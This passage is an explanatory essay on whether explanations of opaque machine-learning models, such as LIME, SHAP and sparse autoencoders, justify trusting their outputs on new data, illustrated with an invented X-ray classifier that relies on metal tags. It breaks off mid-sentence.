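# Explaining opaque machine-learning models, and whether explanations justify trust in new data

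## What are opaque models, explanations and trust in new data?

Explainable artificial intelligence is research on how to explain why machine-learning models produce the outputs they do. A machine-learning model is a program that contains a large set of numbers, called parameters. Instead of writing the program's rules by hand, its developers write a procedure that adjusts the parameters until the program's outputs fit a collection of examples. The finished model may be very accurate, but it is opaque if people with full access to it, including its developers, cannot follow how it gets from an input to an output.

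A deep neural network, the kind of model behind most image recognisers and chatbots, can be opaque even when every parameter is open to inspection. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, explain that the computation has too many steps for a person to go through in a reasonable time, and that the activity of the network's units does not map easily onto features a person would recognise in the data. The philosopher Paul Humphreys, whose definition appears in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, called a process opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all the elements of it that bear on knowledge. By this definition, a model can become less opaque as people learn to study it.

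Beisbart (2026), in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence*, asks whether people are justified in basing their beliefs on the outputs of such systems. The question is hardest for inputs whose right answer nobody has checked yet, which are the inputs people want a model for. Many people take a sensible explanation as a reason to rely on the model for such inputs. What an explanation might add depends on the evidence that developers normally have without one.

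### How a classifier gets its score

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as "diseased" and "healthy". Its developers collect examples with the correct answers and split them at random into two parts. A training procedure uses the first part, the training set, to set the model's parameters. The developers set aside the second part, the held-out data, until the model is finished, then run the model on it and count the share of correct outputs. They cannot use the training set for this count, because a large network can fit its training examples very well even when they are pure noise. Because the split is random, both parts come from the same source or, in statistical terms, the same probability distribution.

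Grote, Genin and Sullivan, in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, spell out what the resulting score guarantees. Before anyone draws the test sample, there is only a small probability that the model's success rate on the sample will differ much from its accuracy over the whole source. How small depends on the number of test cases, N, and on how large a difference, δ, one cares about. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result of this kind, sets a ceiling:

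P(|success rate − accuracy| ≥ δ) ≤ 2 exp(−2Nδ²)

With 1,000 test patients and a difference of five percentage points, the ceiling is about 1.3%. The formula doesn't depend on how the model works, so the method is well suited to opaque models. But the guarantee fails if the developers looked at the held-out data while choosing the model, and it covers only future cases from the same source. Grote and colleagues write that the theory provides no guarantee for any other distribution.

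Researchers call inputs from the training source in-distribution, inputs from elsewhere out-of-distribution, and the difference between the two a distribution shift. Shifts are common, and can happen when a clinic buys a new scanner or when a virus mutates and its early symptoms lose their predictive value. *No Free Dessert in Machine Learning*, an essay in the Mindful Modeler newsletter, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. The first is from seen to unseen data, which a random split measures. The second is from training to application, which requires further assumptions about where the application data will come from.

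The size of the loss varies widely. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a systematic review, found lower performance on outside data in all six of the studies it covered. One classifier fell only from 92.3% to 91.1%. Another still caught the same share of patients with the condition (its sensitivity), but the share of patients without it that it correctly cleared (its specificity) fell from 94% to 70%. In *NeuroPlast*, a chest X-ray classifier trained on children in Guangzhou scored 97.9% within that cohort and 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. It still caught nearly every pneumonia in those images, but labelled about four in ten healthy patients as ill.

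A held-out score therefore still has some use under shift. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that although accuracy figures do not carry over even between similar datasets, the ranking of models often does, at least among the image classifiers of the 2010s. The ranking helps a researcher choose between designs, but a hospital with one model and one patient needs to know how accurate the model is on new data. The held-out score does not show whether that accuracy will be one point lower or twenty.

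### Shortcuts, and an invented X-ray classifier

This is partly because many different rules can earn the same score. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to sort by location. Sorting by shape or, since the moons were smaller, by the number of white pixels would also have passed the original test, so no test on pictures from the same source can tell these rules apart.

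Location in those pictures is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. Medical images contain many possible shortcuts, such as the chest drains that *SHORTKIT-ML* lists as a proxy for collapsed lungs. The following example is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and is loosely based on the pneumonia detectors that Zech, Badgeley and colleagues tested across three hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018).

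A hospital trains a classifier on X-rays of 500 patients with a lung disease and 500 healthy ones. Its staff put a small metal tag in the corner of some images, mostly those from the ward for the very ill, so the tag appears on 95% of the diseased images and 5% of the healthy ones. Suppose the trained model uses only the tag, and outputs "diseased" when it is present and "healthy" when it is not.

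| Patients | Number | Output with the hospital's tags | Output for the same mix without tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, tag | 475 | diseased (right) | healthy (wrong) |
| Diseased, no tag | 25 | healthy (wrong) | healthy (wrong) |
| Healthy, tag | 25 | diseased (wrong) | healthy (right) |
| Healthy, no tag | 475 | healthy (right) | healthy (right) |

The model classifies 950 of 1,000 patients correctly, and it will again score about 95% on held-out patients from the same hospital. At a second hospital that uses no tags, it classifies everyone as healthy. If half the patients there are sick, as at the first hospital, it scores 50% and misses every sick patient. If only 2% were sick, it would score 98% and still miss every case. Vandenburgh (2023) notes in *Machine Learning and Knowledge* that when a disease is rare, almost any model that seldom detects it will be right most of the time.

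A rival model might base its predictions on the lungs and be right 92% of the time at both hospitals. The first hospital would still choose the model that reads the tag if it went by held-out accuracy.

The tag reader is also biased, meaning that it systematically depends on a feature that should not count, whether this causes errors, unfair treatment or both. Shortcuts and biases overlap but are not the same. Geirhos and colleagues mention models that predict hiring decisions from résumés and favour men. If the "right answers" in the data are past decisions that also favoured men, the model's dependence on sex is still a bias, even though it may not reduce accuracy at all on held-out data or next year's applicants.

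### What counts as an explanation

An explanation is an account, meant for a person, of why a model produced an output or how it behaves in general. A local explanation covers one output and is valid at most for inputs close to the one that produced it. An example is "the model labelled this image 'diseased' because of the bright patch in the corner". A global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs, such as "the model outputs 'diseased' whenever an image contains a tag".

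Nearly all explanations of opaque models are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. The alternative is a readable model, one simple enough for a person to follow its whole computation. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, offers a strict test of readability, which is whether a person could take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A sprawling decision tree fails this test, as a neural network does, so the type of model alone doesn't determine whether it is readable. The most common post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. On an X-ray, these scores are shown as a heat map. The LIME method, published in 2016, produces attributions for almost any classifier. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) describes post-hoc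 explanations as accounts of how a model behaved, without establishing how it functions, and notes that local approximations are accurate for only part of the model.

An explanation can also be wrong in ways that are hard to see. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it matches what the model computes. For the tag reader, "there is a cloudy area in the lower left lung" would be plausible but false, while "there is a metal tag in the corner" would be faithful but seem absurd to a radiologist. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not have needed it. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation possibly the worst case,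 for instance when a judge relies on one to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend.

They also doubt that anyone will find a strictly faithful explanation, since an approximation loses information by definition. They prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. Six years later, researchers still have not agreed on how to measure that. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

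Suppose, though, that the first hospital runs a faithful attribution method on a few X-rays, and the heat maps highlight the tag. The staff could not have learned this from the score, because a model that relies on tags has the same score as one that relies on lungs and errs on one patient in twenty. They already know that tags are a local habit, so with the heat maps they can foresee the failure at the second hospital before any patient there is harmed. They could find the same clue in the list of errors, since all 25 missed patients lack a tag and all 25 false alarms have one, but somebody would have to think of tags before sorting the errors that way.

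### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, distinguishes trusting a prediction from trusting a model. Trusting a prediction means being confident enough in one output to act on it, and trusting a model means being confident that it will behave reasonably once in use. A person can easily have either kind of trust without the other. A doctor who looks at a tagged X-ray and sees the disease for herself can act on the output "diseased", even if the model that produced it is useless elsewhere. She can also reject one odd output from a model that deserves her general confidence. Ribeiro and colleagues propose using a single explanation to help people decide whether to trust a prediction, and a varied set of explained cases to help them decide whether to trust a model, since one explanation, they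 write, is not sufficient to assess the model as a whole.

Lipton is suspicious of the word "trust". If it meant only confidence that a model will perform well, a sufficiently accurate model would be trustworthy and explanations would serve no purpose. On Lipton's view, people ask for explanations when a model's test score doesn't fully reflect what they want from it in use. Some people also feel more at ease with a model they understand, which may have no bearing on how it performs. Warranted trust is stricter and means relying on a model with good evidence that it will behave well in the case at hand.

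### From examined cases to new ones

Such evidence has to show both what the model will do with an input that nobody has checked and whether that will be right.

Explanations bear most directly on what a model will do. Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, define an explanation as a hypothesis in ordinary language that predicts the model's output over a stated range of inputs. In their example, a classifier of cows and camels was trained on pictures of cows in meadows and camels in deserts. It fails on pictures from outside that set, and investigation shows that it distinguishes meadows from deserts. Anyone who knows this can predict its output for a camel in a meadow. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to language models, testing explanations on the principle that a faithful one should help an observer predict the model's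 behaviour on related inputs. The first paper limits its claim to the stated range and the second to related inputs, and how far such predictions hold beyond the cases examined has to be tested.

Yet correctly predicting that a classifier will label a camel "cow" is no reason to rely on it. The staff of the second hospital could know exactly what the tag reader will do with every one of their patients, and would refuse it for that reason. Whether an output is right depends on facts outside the model, such as whether the feature it uses still accompanies the disease in the new place. A model that does base its output on the lungs may still fail in a region where another illness clouds them in the same way. Beisbart and Räz report a related argument by the philosopher Emily Sullivan. She argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of insight into how a model relates to the thing it models, hinders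 learning about the world from an opaque model more than the opacity itself does.

Vandenburgh holds that an algorithm is trustworthy only if its users are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This is a high standard, because a belief that is true by luck is not knowledge. Somebody who reads 8:14 off a stopped clock at 8:14 has a true belief, and even a justified one, but does not know the time. The tag reader's correct verdict on a sick patient is lucky in the same way, since without the tag the output would have been "healthy". Philosophers call a belief safe if it could not easily have been wrong, and a model can score 95% while very few of the beliefs it supports are safe.

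Others think this is too strict. According to computational reliabilism, as Grote and colleagues describe it, people may be justified in trusting an opaque model if they have validated it on data representative of its use, it has a record of success, and experts have scrutinized it. Beisbart's example is AlphaFold 2, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. Comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of these predictions are highly accurate, so it seems fair to believe the next one without an explanation of how the model computed it. I find no good objection to this when the next protein resembles those already checked.

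When a hospital has different scanners and practices, trust in the model depends on whether the data are representative of that hospital, and judging that requires some idea of which differences affect the model. Staff could compare the two hospitals' patients by age, sex and severity of illness, find a perfect match, and never think to count the metal tags.

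## Why is it hard to explain an opaque model?

The hospital staff need a faithful explanation of their classifier to learn that the tags matter. Several obstacles make one hard to get, though some have simple remedies. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity. The first is secrecy, when a company or a state withholds its code, parameters or data. The second is lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code. The third is a mismatch between machine learning, which adjusts huge numbers of parameters at once, and the scale and style of human reasoning.

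Disclosure removes secrecy, and a course or a hired expert makes up for a lack of skill. Suppose the hospital gives an expert auditor the training images, the code and every parameter, and lets her stop the computation at any step to read the numbers. She could do the arithmetic in each step by hand, but she may still be unable to explain why a given image came out "diseased", because the mismatch between the model's calculations and human reasoning remains.

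Opaque models are hard to explain partly because they are so large. Llama 3 8B, a small language model by current standards, has about eight billion parameters, and reading one per second without a break would take about 250 years. Programs written by people can also be too long for anyone to read, but their maintainers can manage because the code is divided into named parts with separate jobs, and a reader can skip most of them. Training changes a model's parameters in whatever way reduces the error, whether or not the result has parts that a person can understand.

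The philosopher Boge, working with Paul Grünke, extended Humphreys' definition of opacity into three grades. A process is opaque to a person who does not know all its relevant elements, essentially opaque to a person who cannot come to know them all, and fundamentally opaque if nobody can. Secrecy and lack of skill produce only the first grade. A large network is probably essentially opaque to one unaided reader, but that does not settle how much a research group with good tools could find out.

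### Concepts that share units

A neural network consists of units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and passes on one number, its activation. Finding out what each unit responds to often fails to explain the network, because a concept is spread over many units and each unit helps represent many concepts.

Suppose an X-ray classifier has two units, A and B. A metal tag raises both units by 1, while a cloudy lung raises A by 1 and lowers B by 1.

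| Image shows | A | B | A + B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tag only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloudy lung only | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The next layer of the network can easily recover both concepts by computing the sum and difference of A and B. An observer who watches only A sees the same activation for a tag and for a cloudy lung. Switching B off to see what it does is also misleading, because the two middle rows both become A = 1, B = 0. The network can then no longer distinguish a tag from a disease, even though B was not specific to either.

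Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds in unrelated contexts. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has units. Most concepts are absent from most inputs, so concepts can share units and rarely interfere. If this is right, the meaningful parts of a network are combinations of units, and there are far more possible combinations than units.

### Equal scores, different rules

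Because the model's internals are so hard to read, the auditor might try to infer its rule without reading them. Several rules may get the same held-out score, as in the stars and moons example, but perhaps the training procedure always produces the same one.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that it often does not. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out score. The procedure has no way to choose among them, even when they would behave very differently on other data, so the result depends on accidents such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training, including the starting values of the parameters. The tag reader was a different case, because it scored higher than its rival. D'Amour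 and colleagues cite a real case of that kind, a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions.

Their main experiment trained the same image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, changing only the seed. The 50 copies performed almost identically on ordinary held-out photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs was almost no help in predicting how well it would do on the pixelated ones. The variation between copies depended on how the photographs were altered, and for changes in brightness the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

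Models with similar accuracy can also behave differently. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings and positions, the copies all scored close to 26%. Yet any two of them gave different answers for about half the images, compared with a quarter for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Low accuracy explains some of this disagreement, since there are many ways to be wrong, but studying one copy would still have been a poor way to learn how another behaved.

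Medical models showed the same pattern less sharply. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies differed more on pictures from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. A statistical check suggested that this was not because there were fewer pictures from that camera. Among ten copies of a skin-disease model, accuracy on one skin type varied somewhat more than chance would explain, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory.

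An explanation therefore applies to only one set of parameters, and the auditor cannot deduce it from the training data and the score. If the hospital retrains its classifier on the same images, she has to work out a new explanation.

### Many explanations of one network

Fixing the parameters does not settle the matter either, because several explanations can fit a single network equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations exhaustively. One of their networks computed "exclusive or", a function of two inputs that gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. There is more than one way to compute it:

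- check that at least one input is 1, check that both are, and answer 1 if the first holds without the second
- check for "first but not second", check for "second but not first", and answer 1 if either holds

The two methods always give the same answers but reach them by different steps, so a claim that the network uses one conflicts with a claim that it uses the other.

The network had two inner layers of three units each. The researchers searched for circuits, meaning subsets of the units and connections that reproduce the network's outputs on their own. They found 85 that did so without error. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's units as logical steps and found an average of 536 per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations of the same network.

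They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate methods and searching the network for places where each might be carried out. This test was stricter, because changing a step in the method had to have the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They found 159 placements that passed perfectly, some for each method.

When Méloux and colleagues widened a network's layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions, perhaps because less of the network was idle. They concede that results from toy networks may not carry over to large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear with scale has to show why. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from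 ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone.

If an explanation is only a means of predicting outputs, rival explanations that always predict the same outputs are equally good. Méloux and colleagues give an example from physics: the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. The rival explanations of the toy network also had to agree, because two binary inputs allow only four cases. But an X-ray classifier accepts more images than anyone could list, so two explanations that fit every image examined so far may predict different outputs for the next one.

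### Dictionaries that change with the seed

The same problem affects the most popular tool for finding meaningful combinations of units in language models, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, smaller network trained on the activations of the first. It learns a dictionary of combinations, called features, and rebuilds each pattern of activations by adding up a few of them. If h is the list of activations in a layer and ĥ the rebuilt version, training minimises

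‖h − ĥ‖² + α × (a penalty for using many features at once)

where α sets how heavily the penalty counts. Some versions drop the penalty and simply allow a fixed number of features per pattern. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and describe what they have in common.

Some researchers hoped that the dictionary of features learned by a sparse autoencoder would list the features a model really uses. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two dictionaries of the same model agree. They trained autoencoders on identical data with different random seeds, paired each feature in one dictionary with its best match in the other, and counted a pair as shared if the two pointed in nearly the same direction. For a dictionary of 131,000 features from Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. When they compared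 nine dictionaries of a smaller model, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the other eight. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, but not a complete list of its true parts.

An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that its results were robust to the seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute the difference from their findings to that paper's smaller dictionaries and older design. In their tests, agreement fell as the dictionaries grew. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also concludes that a dictionary can work well without having reproducible features.

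A later study makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2, an early language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about three-quarters of the other runs. Most features came back either almost every time or almost never, and those that never came back had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. Deleting unstable features did far less damage to its predictions of the next word than deleting stable ones, even though the researchers deleted four times as many unstable features to allow for their being active less often.

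The unstable features differed individually from run to run, but together they covered much the same region of the space of possible activations. Much of the disagreement between dictionaries seems to come from dividing the same region in different ways. An explanation that refers to the whole region may therefore still hold when the seed changes, even if one that names a single feature does not.

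### No answer key

Developers can test a classifier by comparing its outputs with the correct labels, but they can't test an explanation method this way because nobody has the correct explanation of an opaque model.

Researchers therefore use substitutes, which can mislead. One common test is to give a language model the description of a feature and see whether it can pick out the texts on which the feature is active. In Paulo and Belrose's study, one feature was described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and it scored 0.87 out of 1 on this test. The feature had no counterpart in the second dictionary, where the nearest match concerned fragments of longer words. The description captured well when the feature was active, but a high score could not show that the model itself relied on such a unit.

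More worryingly, sparse autoencoders can yield features with plausible descriptions even when trained on language models whose parameters are still random, according to work cited by Gerasimov and colleagues. Such models have learned nothing, so a method that produces sensible explanations for a trained network should also be tested on an untrained one, as a drug is tested against a placebo. Asking a language model to explain itself does not solve the problem, because its stated reasons may not match its computation.

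Researchers can instead test a method on a case with a known answer. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from features they had chosen themselves. Where those features were crowded into a small region, the sparse autoencoders found the region but not the features in it. Tests like this can expose a bad method, but a good result is weaker evidence, since a method that recovers a planted structure may still miss what a real model has learned. The "exclusive or" network also suggests that more information about a model won't always reveal a correct answer. The researchers could inspect everything in that network, but their criteria still gave no grounds for singling out one of the 45,000 explanations as correct.

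### Explanation as lossy compression

A usable explanation has to be much shorter than the model, so it works like a compressed photograph, which saves space by discarding detail. How much it must discard depends on how much pattern there is. Take a table of a million yes-or-no answers, each decided by a coin flip. Reproducing all of them takes a million bits, since there is no pattern to exploit. If a share e of errors is acceptable, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression gives the minimum number of bits per answer:

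1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

This comes to about 531,000 bits for the whole table with 10% errors, and about 189,000 with 25% errors. A table that follows the single rule "yes if there is a tag" could be described with perfect accuracy in a few words. Trained models fall somewhere in between.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, states the general limit in terms of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. Any explanation significantly shorter than this must give a different output from the model for at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would itself be a shorter program for the model, which contradicts the definition. The result is proven but weak, because the two may differ only on one input that nobody will ever meet, and the shortest program may be far shorter than the model's list of parameters.

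Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how good the model is. Let X be an input, Y the right output, and Q(Y|X) the probability that the model gives Y. Let C(Y|X) be the length of the shortest program that produces Y from X. Leaving out small terms, they prove that on average

−log Q(Y|X) + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ C(Y|X)

The first term, −log Q(Y|X), is small when the model is good. The idea behind the proof is that someone with a completely faithful explanation can compute the model's probabilities, and then needs only a code of that length to pick out the right answer. The explanation and code together make a program that turns X into Y, so their combined length can't be less than that of the shortest such program. Therefore, if the task is complex and the model is good, a completely faithful explanation must be long.

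The inequality sets only a weak limit for a classifier like the hospital's. The right output is always one of two words, and a tiny program can print either, so C(Y|X) is tiny. The limit can matter for chatbots and image generators, whose outputs are long. Even there, Suzuki and Wang admit that computing the complexity of a real task is practically impossible, and they leave open how faithful a short, imperfect explanation could be. They advise explaining only the parts of a model's behaviour that matter for the application. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further. Because explanations lose detail, she prefers readable models wherever the stakes are high.

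Méloux and colleagues cite studies in which researchers removed many of a network's connections with little effect on its performance. But even a much smaller network can be too large to read. Llama 3 8B, for example, would still take 25 years to read with nine-tenths of its parameters removed.

The larger practical risk is that an explanation fitted to familiar data tends to omit whatever is rare in those data, and a distribution shift can make the omitted cases common. Suppose the tag reader had a second rule and also output "diseased" for any overexposed image without a tag. At the first hospital, only 20 images in 1,000 are like that, so "it goes by the tag" correctly predicts 98% of the outputs, and leaving out the second rule seems a reasonable way to keep the explanation short. The second hospital uses no tags. If its old machine overexposes 400 images in 1,000, the same explanation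 predicts only 60% of the outputs there.

### Simplification in science

An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful, as explanations in physics often are. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a thrown tennis ball, whose flight a few quantities and a simple equation predict with great accuracy, even though the equation leaves out nearly everything about the ball.

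The equations of motion follow from a theory that also covers other objects and lets physicists work out when a neglected influence, such as air resistance, will matter. Their success as a simplification therefore does not show that existing explanations of networks are good simplifications. Biderman and colleagues compare AI research to early aviation, when designers adjusted wings by trial and error. The Wright brothers then measured lift and drag in a wind tunnel, but flight became a predictable branch of engineering only with modern aerodynamics. Biderman and colleagues argue that most work on the insides of networks still describes a single finished model.

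Some regularities may hold across models. Biderman and colleagues cite a study that found the same high-level mechanisms in language models of different sizes and at different stages of training. They also point out that a researcher who studies a phenomenon across many random seeds implicitly treats whatever varies between them as noise. That is reasonable for a general theory of networks, but a hospital runs one copy with one seed, and in D'Amour and colleagues' experiment the seed alone made some copies much better than others at recognising pixelated photographs.

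## What does an explanation of a single output establish?

Because whole networks are so hard to explain, the most widely used methods explain one output at a time. Their designers hope that even a complicated model behaves simply close to a single input. The best-known example is LIME, from Ribeiro and colleagues. Suppose the hospital staff use it to find out why the tag reader labelled one patient's X-ray "diseased". LIME takes four steps:

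1. It divides the X-ray into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, say 50 of them, and makes several thousand altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
2. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the outputs. It needs no access to the parameters.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
4. It fits a linear model to the weighted results. This model assigns scores to a handful of patches and predicts the classifier's output by adding up the scores of those still visible.

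The scores are the explanation. In symbols, let x be the X-ray, f the classifier, z an altered copy, z′ the list of patches still visible in z, and g the linear model. LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g), where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum runs over all the copies. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight πₓ falls as that distance grows. Ω(g) penalizes complexity, in practice by limiting how many patches may have a score. An exact solution would take too long, so LIME first picks the patches with a standard selection method and then fits their scores by least squares.

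LIME works perfectly on the tag reader. If the tag lies inside one patch, the reader outputs "diseased" whenever that patch is visible and "healthy" whenever it is grey. A linear model with a score of 1 for that patch and 0 for all the others therefore fits every copy without error.

Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation locally faithful if it matches how the model behaves near the input. Here, the nearby inputs are copies of one patient's X-ray with parts greyed out. The staff can measure the fit by comparing g with f on these copies. A good fit establishes how the output depends on those parts of the image, but not what the classifier will do with another patient's X-ray, which isn't a greyed-out copy of this one. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter near one input may not matter overall, and vice versa.

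LIME's explanation is also limited to what patches can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches can explain. For the same reason, LIME would miss a second rule the tag reader might have, which is to label any overexposed image without a tag "diseased". Its explanation of a tagged, normally exposed X-ray would fit perfectly without revealing that rule. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

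### Shapley values and the AND/OR example

LIME's users have to choose the distance, the weights and the penalty, and different choices can give different scores. Lundberg and Lee wanted a method with a firmer basis, and proposed SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from the game-theory problem of how the members of a team should divide their earnings. It treats the features as the team and the model's output as the earnings.

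The calculation starts from a baseline, which is an input, or an average over many inputs, that represents having no information about the case. It replaces the baseline values with the real ones, one feature at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. The change depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. If F is the set of all features, the score of feature i is

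φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their real values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. A missing feature must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score must not fall. Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return exactly the Shapley values.

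These conditions ensure a consistent division of credit for an output that the model has already given. They do much less to settle what it will output next. Take a classifier with two yes-or-no inputs, a cloudy lung and a metal tag, and let the baseline be (0,0), an image with neither. A patient has both, so the input is (1,1), and the output is 1, "diseased". With two features there are only two orders, and the formula becomes

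φ(lung) = ½ [f(1,0) − f(0,0)] + ½ [f(1,1) − f(0,1)]

Suppose the model requires both signs (AND). Adding the cloudy lung first changes nothing, and adding it after the tag raises the output from 0 to 1, so its score is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5. If either sign is enough (OR), adding the cloudy lung first raises the output from 0 to 1, and adding it after the tag changes nothing, so its score is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. The tag also scores 0.5 in both cases, because the two inputs play identical roles.

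| Rule the model follows | Score for lung | Score for tag | Output for (1,0): cloudy lung, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung AND tag | 0.5 | 0.5 | healthy |
| Lung OR tag | 0.5 | 0.5 | diseased |
| Lung only | 1 | 0 | diseased |
| Tag only | 0 | 1 | healthy |

AND and OR have the same explanation at (1,1) but opposite outputs at (1,0). At a second hospital that uses no tags, the AND model would miss every sick patient, while the OR model's output would depend only on the lungs. The explanation's scores are correct for both models, but someone who has only those scores cannot tell which model the hospital bought.

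The scores can still help identify the model's rule. If the staff know it is one of the four in the table, scores of 0.5 and 0.5 rule out two, and running the model once on (1,0) distinguishes the other two. A different baseline would also separate AND from OR. If v(S) averages over all four combinations of lung and tag, counted equally, each feature scores 0.375 under AND and 0.125 under OR. But changing the baseline doesn't remove the problem for more complex models.

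### Impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method that is complete and linear. Completeness is Lundberg and Lee's condition that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. Linearity means that if the model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method that follows the model's slope along a straight line from the baseline to the input.

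The theorem concerns what happens to the output when one feature varies within some neighbourhood of the input, and it rests on two assumptions:

- The feature can take a continuous range of values around the input, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood.
- The possible models include ones that behave in the ways under discussion inside the neighbourhood and are made up of simple straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough for this.

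For any two behaviours, such as "the output rises with income" and "the output falls with income", and any score, there is a model with the first behaviour and a model with the second in which income gets that same score. A user who tries to tell the two behaviours apart from the scores alone is therefore not guaranteed to do better than guessing. For any test the user applies, the worst-case sensitivity and specificity add up to at most 1, the same total as for a coin flip.

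The proof relies on the baseline, which makes a feature's score depend partly on what the model does far from the input. One can change the model there to give the score any desired value, without changing the model's behaviour near the input. So a positive score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the model ignores the feature. Bilodeau and colleagues point to researchers who made the second inference in an analysis of clinical trials, taking Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

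Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, to test whether the problem arises in models that nobody has deliberately altered. They used each method's scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in nearly every case. Simpler methods that use only the model's behavior near the input, including LIME and the plain gradient (the slope of the output at the input), did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was close to guessing. The image features were single pixels, so the image results are weaker evidence about a patch the size of a metal tag.

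In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) asked more generally whether each of four kinds of explanation rules out anything about a model's outputs on other inputs, when a person already knows the type of model and the output being explained. They call an explanation informative if it does. The scores in the lung and tag example are informative in this sense because they exclude two of the four rules.

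For data in tables, they proved that the answer is often no:

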